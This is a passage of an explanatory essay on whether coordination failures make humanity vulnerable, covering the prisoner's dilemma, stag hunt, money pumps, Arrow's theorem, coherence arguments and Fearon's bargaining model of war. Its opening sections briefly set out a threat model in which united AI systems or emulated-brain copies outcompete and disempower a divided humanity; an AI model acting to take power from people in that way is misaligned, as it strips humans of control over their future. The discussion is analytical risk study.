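# Coordination failure and catastrophic risk: whether divided agents lose to united ones

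## The claim and the terms it uses

A coordination failure occurs when a group ends up with an outcome that every member likes less than another they could have reached together. Examples include fishing fleets that empty a sea they all depend on, and two states that arm against each other until both are poorer but no safer. Philosophers were describing such failures in the eighteenth century, and game theorists have since formalised them. More recent writers on catastrophic risk treat them as a way a civilisation might destroy itself, or lose its place to a rival that does not suffer from them.

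1. A group whose members cannot act together forgoes gains it could have had, and an outsider can play its members off against one another.
2. A rival that acts as one captures those gains.
3. Humanity is such a group.
4. Advanced AI systems could be such a rival.

Therefore humanity's disunity is itself a source of catastrophic risk.

The catastrophe these writers mostly have in mind is an existential catastrophe, an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of what it could have become. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argues that human power has outgrown human wisdom, and he counts coordination among the things humanity lacks. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe this century at one in six. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value (the worth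 of each possible future, weighted by its probability). An event that left a good future possible but very unlikely would count as an existential catastrophe under the second kind of definition, but perhaps not under the first. The argument above does not depend on a precise definition.

Other terms describe how power is arranged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks). A moral code could also qualify if everyone came to follow it because its followers favoured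 one another. A future is unipolar when one dominant power shapes it, and multipolar when several powers do and none can overrule the rest.

All singletons, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom remarks that intelligent species with this ability may, in the long run, develop very differently from species without it. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to a chapter of his later book *Superintelligence*, summarises a stronger version of this idea, that human intelligence would already be enough to colonise much of the reachable universe if humanity were patient, alert to existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents.

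### Three routes to disaster

Not every version of the conclusion depends on all four premises, because disunity could end badly in three quite different ways.

A group can harm itself even when it has no rival. The standard example is an arms race that ends in nuclear war, which can happen without AI. It requires only that a divided group forgoes gains (here, peace) and that humanity is such a group.

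Competition can also gradually lead a group into a state that its members would never have chosen. Nobody attacks anybody, and there may be no moment when things visibly go wrong. Each member adopts whatever keeps it competitive, and those who decline fall behind. Bostrom gives two examples. One is a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone was racing for, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts in the absence of a singleton. The other is evolutionary pathways that end in dystopia.

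Another route is defeat by a more united competitor, and it is the only one that depends on the premises about a rival. The rival could be human, such as a small elite that uses a decisive technological lead against everyone else, but the fourth premise concerns AI. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes one form an AI rival could take. If software could reproduce the workings of a human brain, its owners could copy it cheaply, and Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

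People often cite evidence for one of these routes as if it supported another. A nuclear near miss is evidence about self-inflicted harm, but it is very little evidence about whether AI systems would act as one. The remedies differ too. Making AI systems worse at cooperating with each other might help against defeat by a united rival, but it would do nothing to stop two governments from racing.

A disaster involving many AI systems also would not show that they had coordinated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how systems that share models, data or instructions can make the same error at once, and how dependencies between institutions then spread the damage with no AI directing it. A rival also might not need much unity to win. In the online discussion *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, a participant who doubts that AIs would be especially good at coordinating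 still grants that humans could end up without power. So the fourth premise could be false and the defeat could still happen through sheer strength or numbers, although disunity would then not be the main cause.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Much of the theory relies on two small games. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and each entry lists your payoff first.

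| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You confess | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other prisoner stays silent, confessing gets you 4 instead of 3. If the other confesses, confessing gets you 2 instead of 1. Confessing is better either way, so both confess and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by staying silent. You need to know only your own preferences to reach this result, not the other prisoner's. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party does best by acting one way, yet all would be better off if all acted another way.

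Most retellings of the story pass over the prosecutor, a single agent facing a divided pair. The prosecutor designs the offers so that each prisoner's best reply hurts the other, and wins two robbery convictions. This illustrates the first two premises of the argument.

The prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement that changes the payoffs. A promise of silence does not help the prisoners, because someone who has promised still gains by confessing. Suppose they belong to a gang that punishes confession with a penalty worth 1.5. Confessing then yields 2.5 if the partner stays silent and 0.5 if the partner confesses, while silence still yields 3 and 1. Silence is now better in both cases, and with these numbers any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

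The stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, looks similar and works differently. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives these values:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither hunter is tempted to cheat, because each does best by hunting whatever the other hunts. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. But each may hunt hare out of doubt about the other, so to hunt stag they need what Skyrms calls "a measure of trust". A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare. With these payoffs, the stag is the better choice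 only when the chance that the other hunter joins in exceeds three quarters.

The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is clearest when the players move in turn. Hume described a prisoner's dilemma between two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping with each other's harvests, but the one whose corn ripens first has no reason to return the favour once his own harvest is in. The other foresees this and refuses to help, and both lose their harvests. Seeing the other player cooperate first gives no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but it does in a stag hunt, where a hunter who sees the other take up a post does best by joining him.

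Repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which is the easier game. Suppose two players face the dilemma above and each round has a 0.6 chance of leading to another, so that they play 2.5 rounds on average. Skyrms compares a player who always defects (that is, confesses) with one who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Two conditional cooperators get 7.5 each, and two constant defectors get 5 each. When the types meet, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 4. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, which makes the game a stag hunt, but players still need a reason to trust each other to cooperate. If the chance of another round falls below one half, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. This matters for catastrophic risk because a move that wins everything or ends everything leaves no next round in which anyone could punish it.

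*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* supports the optimistic reading, arguing that some means of enforcement is usually available. But it adds that repeated games tend to have many equilibria that suit the players differently, and players who hold out for incompatible ones can end up punishing each other forever.

Trust is harder in larger groups. Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand hardly could. If the hunt succeeds only when everyone takes part, and the payoffs are those in the table, a hunter with one partner needs that partner to be 75% reliable, while one with 999 partners who decide independently needs each of them to be about 99.97% reliable.

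Groups can also get stuck with a worse outcome. Skyrms describes models in which more successful strategies spread through a population. A population of hare hunters keeps hunting hare, because the first few to try for a stag usually catch nothing. With occasional random mistakes, the population sometimes switches between hare and stag, but it spends almost all its time hunting hare. The prospects improve when individuals can choose their partners. In a model that Skyrms built with Robin Pemantle, stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the rest slowly imitate them, provided that people change partners faster than they change strategies. States, however, have limited choice about which other states they deal with.

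Which game a real situation resembles depends on its payoffs, and it's easy to guess wrong. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, imagines two sides deciding whether to build a powerful technology. Each side loses 1 by building, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. That is a prisoner's dilemma. If building by either side also brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case both lose 10, then building alone is worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if nobody builds. Each side should then do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of destruction passes 45%, and above 90% neither side should build even if the other does. Grace says the numbers are made up, but the example shows that calling a situation a race doesn't establish which game it is.

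### How well humanity already coordinates

People disagree sharply about the third premise, that humanity is a group whose members cannot act together. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020) describes this disagreement among people working on existential risk. Those who thought humanity was bad at coordination tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40% to 80%, while those who thought it was good at coordination tended to put it at 1% to 10%.

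One commenter on the essay, writing as Dagon, calls humanity "AMAZING at coordination" and points to supply chains. People use dozens of things every day that they could never make alone, and even a pencil takes the work of strangers who will never meet. This is better evidence than it may seem, because people in every working market have found some way round a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an ordinary exchange has this structure, since each trader would do best to receive the other's goods and keep their own.

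The record on rare disasters is evidence against this. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) treats covid as a clear failure to prepare for an unlikely but severe threat, and Buck adds climate change and state bioweapons programmes. Dagon answers that people are bad at weighing enormous risks, which is a different fault from being bad at coordination. Another commenter, Vaniver, replies that shared resources are ruined even when everyone judges the risk correctly, so long as the benefits go to a few and the harms fall on many. Both are probably partly right. A government that underrates pandemics would prepare badly even if it ruled the whole world, so part of the covid failure isn't evidence against disunity.

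The camps disagree most about the nuclear record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has detonated by accident. Buck concedes losing a bet on those outcomes, but thinks a pessimist would have won most bets on conduct, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine. David Manheim disputes this, citing arms treaties, international inspections, and the decisions of South Africa, Libya and several former Soviet republics to give up their weapons or programmes. Grace points to human cloning, which countries have barely pursued despite its possible advantages and the lack of any explicit agreement among them.

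The good record may be luck, or it may be misleading because nobody would have survived to observe an extinction. Rohin Shah answers that a man-made disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of observers, and that none has happened. The Second World War killed about 2%. That seems a fair reply to the worry about survivors, though eighty years with one kind of weapon is a short record from which to infer skill rather than luck. Shah also limits the claim to accidents, which nearly everyone wants to prevent, whereas a war may serve someone's interests.

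A narrower form of the premise is easier to defend. People coordinate very well when they deal with each other repeatedly and when courts or reputation deter cheating. They do worse when a danger is rare, the harm would fall mostly on others, and no authority governs all the parties. Many possible existential catastrophes fit that description. To avoid a self-inflicted catastrophe, humanity has to coordinate well enough for the particular danger. Against a united competitor, it would have to coordinate better than the competitor does, and evidence about humans alone cannot show whether it would.

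## What it means for a group to act coherently, and what incoherence costs

A single agent's choices are usually considered coherent when they fit together as if they served one consistent set of aims. A group acts coherently, or as one, when its choices fit together in the same way. The aims can be wicked or pointless, so long as the choices don't undo one another.

The standard test of coherence is the money pump. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean in 1955 has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige lowers the pay only a little. But you prefer assistant to full, because the difference in pay is large. You start with the full professorship. You pay the dean $20 to swap it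 for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. You have now paid $60 for the contract you started with, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

Economists usually mean something stronger by coherence, namely that the agent maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number (its utility), averages those numbers according to how likely each outcome is, and picks the option with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

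- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

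The professor's preferences violate transitivity.

### Majority voting in circles

A group can fail the test even when every member passes it, as the French mathematician Condorcet found in the 1780s. Suppose that a council of three needs a site for a hospital and ranks the candidates like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | River | Hill | Station |
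| Omar | Hill | Station | River |
| Lena | Station | River | Hill |

Ruth and Lena prefer the river to the hill, Ruth and Omar prefer the hill to the station, and Omar and Lena prefer the station to the river. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each councillor's own preferences are consistent.

Suppose each councillor values a first choice at $300,000, a second at $200,000 and a third at $100,000, and they share all costs equally. The council owns the river site. A developer owns the other two and charges $30,000 a swap. When the developer offers the station, Omar and Lena each gain $100,000 for $10,000 in fees, and they outvote Ruth, who loses $210,000 including her share of the fee. The developer then offers the hill, which Ruth and Omar accept over Lena's objection, and finally the river, which Ruth and Lena accept over Omar's. The council owns the river site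 again, but it has paid the developer $90,000, or $30,000 per councillor.

Gustafsson points out that an agent who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this scheme by reasoning backwards from the last one. Omar and Lena would see that buying the hill leads only to buying back the river, and would vote to stop at the station. But Gustafsson also describes a pump that works on agents with foresight. Adapted to the council, it consists of three offers in a fixed order, and the offers end once the council accepts one. First, the council can pay $30,000 to keep the river site. If it declines, it can swap the river for the hill at no charge. If it declines that too, it can swap the river for the station, also at no charge.

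In the last vote, the station would beat the river. The middle vote is therefore in effect between the hill and the station, and the hill would win. So the first vote is in effect between the hill and the river site at $10,000 each, and Ruth and Lena vote to pay. The council pays $30,000 for the river site, which it already had, even though everyone foresaw this. In Gustafsson's longer series of offers, a single agent with cyclic preferences pays more than $1,000,000 at the first step.

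An outsider can also profit without charging anything. If the council votes on two of the sites and then votes between the winner and the third, whichever site enters last wins. Anyone who controls the order of the votes can therefore use the members' disagreement to choose the result, without deceiving any of them.

The council has no way to strike bargains. If it did, Ruth could offer Omar and Lena $95,000 each to refuse the first swap. That is more than the $90,000 the swap is worth to each of them, and Ruth would lose $190,000 instead of $210,000.

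### Arrow's theorem and the discursive dilemma

It is natural to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule is entirely free of such trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, he asked for a procedure that turns the members' rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

- Social Ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
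- Unrestricted Domain: the procedure can handle any rankings the members might have.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: how the group ranks X against Y depends only on how the members rank X against Y.

With three or more options, and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure meets all five.

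Majority voting fails only the first condition, and dictatorship fails only the condition that forbids it. Scoring systems fail the last condition. Suppose a first place earns two points and a second place one, three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B wins by 7 points to 6. If those two voters move C to the bottom, A wins by 8 to 7, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

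Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee of coherence, but it doesn't show that real groups often have cyclic preferences or that they choose badly. With only two options, majority voting works well. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only procedure that satisfies a short list of attractive conditions, as List and Pettit note in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Duncan Black proved that it still works with more options, for an odd number of voters, if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, as people might with the size of a budget. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that Condorcet's example breaks Black's condition however one arranges the options. Arrow's procedures also use only rankings, so they can't take into account that Ruth loses more than Omar gains.

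Beliefs raise a similar problem. A three-member safety board might have to judge whether a dam has cracked, whether a crack would flood the town, and whether both are true.

| | The dam has cracked | A crack would flood the town | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each member of a group holds consistent judgments, but the majority's judgments are inconsistent. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved a general impossibility result that the dilemma illustrates. It applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions and their conjunction. No procedure always gives such a group complete and consistent judgments if it accepts any complete and consistent judgments from the members,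 counts all members equally, and settles every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

The board could lose money this way too. Suppose it pays $90 for a ticket worth $100 if the dam has cracked, and $90 for one worth $100 if a crack would flood the town. Since the majority doubts that both claims are true, the board also sells, for $10, a ticket that pays the buyer $100 if both are. The board loses at least $70 whatever the facts are.

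A group can avoid inconsistency by voting on only some of the questions. The board could vote on the first two and deduce the third, in which case it would evacuate the town, or vote only on the third, in which case it wouldn't. Both methods are consistent, but they lead to opposite decisions from the same opinions, so whoever picks the method may be picking the outcome. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority judgments stay consistent, even when members disagree, if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. The members of the dam board can't be lined up this way.

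### Waste without an exploiter

In the pumps so far, someone profits from the group's incoherence, but incoherence can be just as wasteful when nobody does. Suppose one government agency pays $1 million for each life it saves and another pays $10 million, and each could expand or cut back its work at that price. Moving $10 million from the second agency to the first would save ten lives and lose one, so the government could save nine more people without spending more.

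A hospital administrator has $100 million to spend, in an example adapted from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk. A new dialysis machine would save three lives for $100,000, a liver transplant one life for $1 million, and training nurses in hygiene an expected hundred lives for $10,000. An administrator who saves as many people as the budget allows will act as if a life had a single price, taking the options that cost less per life and refusing those that cost more. They may never think of such a price, and may find the idea repugnant. But if no single price fits their choices, the same money could have saved more lives. Yudkowsky adds that the rule is only approximate when projects are large and indivisible, since a good option may cost more than the remaining budget.

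The agencies might reply that they save different kinds of people. A government could care more about children than about the old, so a gap in price proves nothing by itself. But the government's relative values must stay consistent across its choices. Yudkowsky imagines a trader with eight apples and one orange who gives all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. The trader ends up with five apples and one orange, a loss of three apples with nothing gained, however much he values oranges.

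An agent caught in a money pump loses even if nobody collects the money. Yudkowsky notes that the penny paid for each trade can stand for time spent moving pizza slices around in circles, which nobody gets back. For a divided humanity, this kind of waste may well be a larger loss than exploitation, since money spent at inconsistent prices is lost whether or not a rival exists to take advantage.

### The weighted sum

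In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed what a group that avoided these problems would look like. Suppose that every member satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, that the group's own preferences satisfy them too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also favours any change that benefits some members and harms none, all the weights can be positive.

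Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's because it concerns one set of people with fixed preferences, whereas Arrow wanted a rule for every possible set. It also uses how strongly people prefer things, as revealed by the gambles they would accept. If the hospital council gave its members equal weight and measured their utility in dollars, it would value each site at $600,000 and refuse any swap that carried a fee. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, which is usually what people fight over.

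A related result concerns efficient outcomes, those for which no available alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. If the members agree about probabilities and can settle matters by lottery, any efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with no negative weights. In this sense an efficient group acts as if it were one maximiser. With two people, each available outcome is a point on a graph with one person's utility along each axis. Lotteries fill in the gaps between the points, so the available outcomes form a region without dents. An efficient outcome lies on the region's upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

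The group has to use the same weights for every decision, and real groups go wrong by using different ones. Suppose a coalition of two parties must choose a transport plan and a schools plan. One transport plan is worth 3 to the first party and nothing to the second, and the other is worth nothing to the first and 1 to the second. One schools plan is worth 1 to the first party and nothing to the second, and the other is worth nothing to the first and 3 to the second. If the second party gets its way on transport and the first on schools, each ends up with 1. If they swap, each gets 3. Neither of the original decisions looked wasteful on its own. The two agencies make the same mistake when they put different prices on a life.

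Members who disagree about probabilities will want to bet with each other, and the winner of a bet gains a larger claim, so a single fixed set of weights may no longer describe the group. Agents who share beliefs and want to replace their separate aims with one compromise aim (value merging) could use a weighted sum of those aims.

### Does an incoherent group lose?

An incoherent group could do better by its members' own standards. The claim that it will lose to somebody goes further, and Gustafsson does not make it. He argues that cyclic preferences are irrational, and says explicitly that he is not trying to show that they are likely to do any harm.

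Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that the losses caused by inconsistent preferences create pressure to remove them. It describes someone who will pay $50 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley. After wasting $150 on taxis, this person may notice and change. If the traveller is an AI, its programmers may notice instead. They can recognise the loss without knowing any decision theory. Yudkowsky infers that a highly optimised agent would already have removed any harmful inconsistency simple enough for humans to foresee. He allows that the process that shapes the agent might overlook some kind of inconsistency, or that the inconsistency might be harmless and so not worth fixing.

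Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes three ways such pressure could operate. The agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may favour coherent designs, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. All three could apply to groups. The hospital council might change its rules after one bad loop, a constitution's drafters might foresee the problem, or better-run councils might attract more residents and money.

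AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues only that the pressure towards coherence is greater than zero. *Agency and Coherence* adds that the pressure is weaker when there are no coherent, unscrupulous agents around to exploit incoherence. Grace points out that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and cites the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But when both probabilities are halved, most prefer the 45% chance of $5 million to the 50% chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky shows how someone with both preferences could pay a penny to switch gambles before a coin toss and another penny to switch back afterwards.

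This seems to me the best evidence against a direct step from "incoherent" to "will lose".

How much incoherence handicaps a group depends on how much the group loses to it, how soon someone notices the loss, and how evenly matched the competitors are otherwise. Humans have never been coherent, yet they have displaced every other large animal. A group that wastes a fifth of its resources still has more to use than a perfectly coherent rival that started with half as much.

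### Preferences with gaps

Cycles are the clearest kind of incoherence, but more often a divided group has no preference between two options because its members cannot agree on which is better. This violates completeness, and researchers have long disagreed about whether it harms the group.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argued that writers on AI safety often misstate what certain theorems prove. They cite the theorems to show that any agent who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose a plan when a better one is available, and Thornley found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior plans, but it assumes that preferences are complete. One commenter answered with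 a short proof that an agent who puts a price on every possible move and cannot be money-pumped has no cycles in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding cycles falls well short of maximising expected utility. By the end they agreed on nearly all the facts, but not on whether writers on AI safety had been making a major error.

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You prefer neither, and you still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg, so you aren't merely indifferent. If you hold the egg, you might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but you have lost a dollar. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you turned down earlier. Having given up the egg, you refuse the egg minus a dollar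 and keep the album. The policy never requires you to act against a preference, and it protects you from every money pump of this kind.

Gustafsson would object that the egg is a sunk cost by then, and that only the options still open should guide a choice. He uses that principle, and a rule of caution about one's own future choices, to construct a money pump that forces an agent with gaps in its preferences to pay. The principle may be right as an account of rationality, but it is a weak prediction of behavior, because nothing prevents a capable agent from adopting Thornley's policy and keeping the dollar. A group would find the policy harder to follow than a person would, because it has to remember what it turned down, and a new government may not feel bound by what the last one gave up.

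John Wentworth has argued both sides of this question for groups. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagines a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous consent. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it has. It has no complete ranking of pizzas, but nobody can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, because both members must agree to every change. Wentworth thought markets were like this. Traders accept only deals that suit them and never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the trades a market will accept depend on which traders have grown rich.

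Four years later Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argued that such a committee does lose something, because its members could sign a contract. They use themselves as the example:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose, in a simplified version, that they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They then get one offer to switch, to anchovy if they have mushroom or to pepperoni if they have anchovy. With both vetoes, David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up their vetoes in advance, David's rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

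The bargain would hurt David if they started with anchovy nine times out of ten. He would usually be giving up his favourite, and his expected value would fall from 2.8 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto only one time in nine, anchovy turns up as often as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom, and each man's expected value rises by 0.1. They conclude that members of a group have an incentive to keep signing such contracts until the group acts like a single maximiser. They list several possible obstacles, including different beliefs about which offers will come and a breakdown in the bargaining.

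Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied with proofs that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still never pick a plan that is worse than another it could have had. The agent looks ahead over all the choices it might face, rules out any plan it likes less than another, and picks freely from the rest. A commenter on the paper objected that this only moves the filling of the gaps to the start. Petersen's result is closer than it looks to the one he was answering, because a committee that planned ahead in his way would compare the plan with vetoes to the plan without them, see that both members prefer the second, and adopt it, which for a group means agreeing to a contract.

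So a group that deadlocks because its preferences are incomplete can avoid the money pump, in which an agent pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it began. But it can miss gains that require an agreement made in advance. To get those gains, its members must trust each other to give up their vetoes when the time comes.

### Cooperation, shared values, command and competence

A group can follow a fair procedure together and still be incoherent. The members of the hospital council vote honestly, accept defeat and pay their share, but the developer takes $90,000 from them. They cooperate in the ordinary sense, though someone might say that real cooperation would have included Ruth's side payments, and it is hard to say exactly what counts as cooperation.

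Shared goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to act coherently. The two agencies may both care only about saving lives, and still fail to save nine people they could have saved, because each looks only at its own budget. John and David have opposed tastes in pizza, but once they have signed their contract they act on a single ranking.

A dictator with consistent preferences gives a group a consistent ranking, but central command doesn't guarantee coherence. In Grace's example, a company cycles through three chief executives. Somebody is always in charge, but one week the company expands into textiles and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. Markets are harder to classify, because they have no commander but are very difficult to exploit. Whether they are coherent depends on whether traders have signed all the contracts that would benefit them. Wentworth and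 Lorell remark that anyone who thinks some of these contracts are missing should be able to get rich by arranging them.

Coherence also differs from competence. Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground twitching might want exactly those twitches, in which case it is perfectly coherent but achieves nothing else. Grace answers that coherence depends on what the creature wants, which an observer may not be able to infer from its movements. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other drive.

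## Why agents who would all gain from an agreement fail to reach one

The couple stuck in the parked car could drive to the mountain this weekend and the sea the next, and both would prefer that to sitting in the car. In most coordination failures, the parties have a similar option that they would all prefer, so the question is why they don't take it.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. Suppose it would earn the rancher $2. If the rancher has to pay for damage, he won't keep the steer. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to get rid of it, and both come out ahead. The rancher gives up the steer in either case, and the law affects only who pays whom.

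Other economists turned this into the Coase theorem. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) counts dozens of versions and defends one. Its central claim is that rational agents who can bargain at no cost will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase himself was more interested in what happens when bargaining is costly. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it, and this often costs more than they would gain from the agreement.

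If the theorem is right, every missed bargain was blocked by some cost. Critics call this a tautology because one can label anything that goes wrong a transaction cost. That complaint is fair for some versions of the theorem, but the theorem still rules out the popular explanation that a negotiation failed because the two sides wanted different things. The rancher and the farmer want different things and still reach a deal.

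With three parties, bargaining can fail even when negotiating costs nothing. Medema describes an example by Aivazian and Callen in which two factories pollute a third business. Alone, the smaller factory would earn $3,000, the larger factory $8,000 and the victim $24,000. The two factories could earn $15,000 together, the smaller factory and the victim $31,000, the larger factory and the victim $36,000, and all three $40,000. The total is highest when all three join, but no way of sharing the $40,000 is stable. The amounts the three possible pairs could earn add up to $82,000. Under any division of the $40,000, the pairs' shares add up to only $80,000, because each party belongs to two pairs. Some pair can therefore always do better by leaving, and the talks can cycle as the hospital council's votes did. Coase replied that the parties would come to see this and settle, or would sign contracts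 with penalties for leaving. Such cases also seem to be exceptions, since Robson calculated that the Coase theorem holds five times in six if all payoffs are equally likely.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting takes lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree on a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Many familiar explanations of war don't show why the two sides fight instead, including the facts that no world government stops states from attacking each other and that the winner can gain more from a war than it loses.

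Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and let x be A's share of it, from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. The war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the shares. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − c_A, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer peace whenever

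p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Fearon calls the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. Such a settlement exists whenever war costs both sides anything, however much they dislike each other. If two sides are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning it all, and war costs each side $20, then war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

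The argument assumes that the states can divide the prize, and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake. It also treats each state as a single person. Fearon leaves out leaders who gain from a war while their citizens bear the losses, although he considers such cases very important in practice. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) points out that many models of war omit the cost of peace when both sides have to stay armed to preserve it. A state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever.

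### Secrets and bluffs

If each side in the $100 dispute were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. But perfectly rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so this disagreement requires private information, meaning that at least one side knows something the other doesn't. Private information alone shouldn't cause a war, because the two sides could tell each other what they know, but Fearon argues that they also have reasons to lie.

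Suppose A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and thinks it equally likely that a war would cost B $5 or $45. To avoid a war, B would give up at most $55 if its cost is low and at most $95 if its cost is high. If A demands $55, it gets $55 for certain. If A demands $95, it has an even chance of getting $95 and an even chance of a war worth $30 to A, for an average of $62.50. A does better on average by demanding $95, so it accepts a 50% risk of war.

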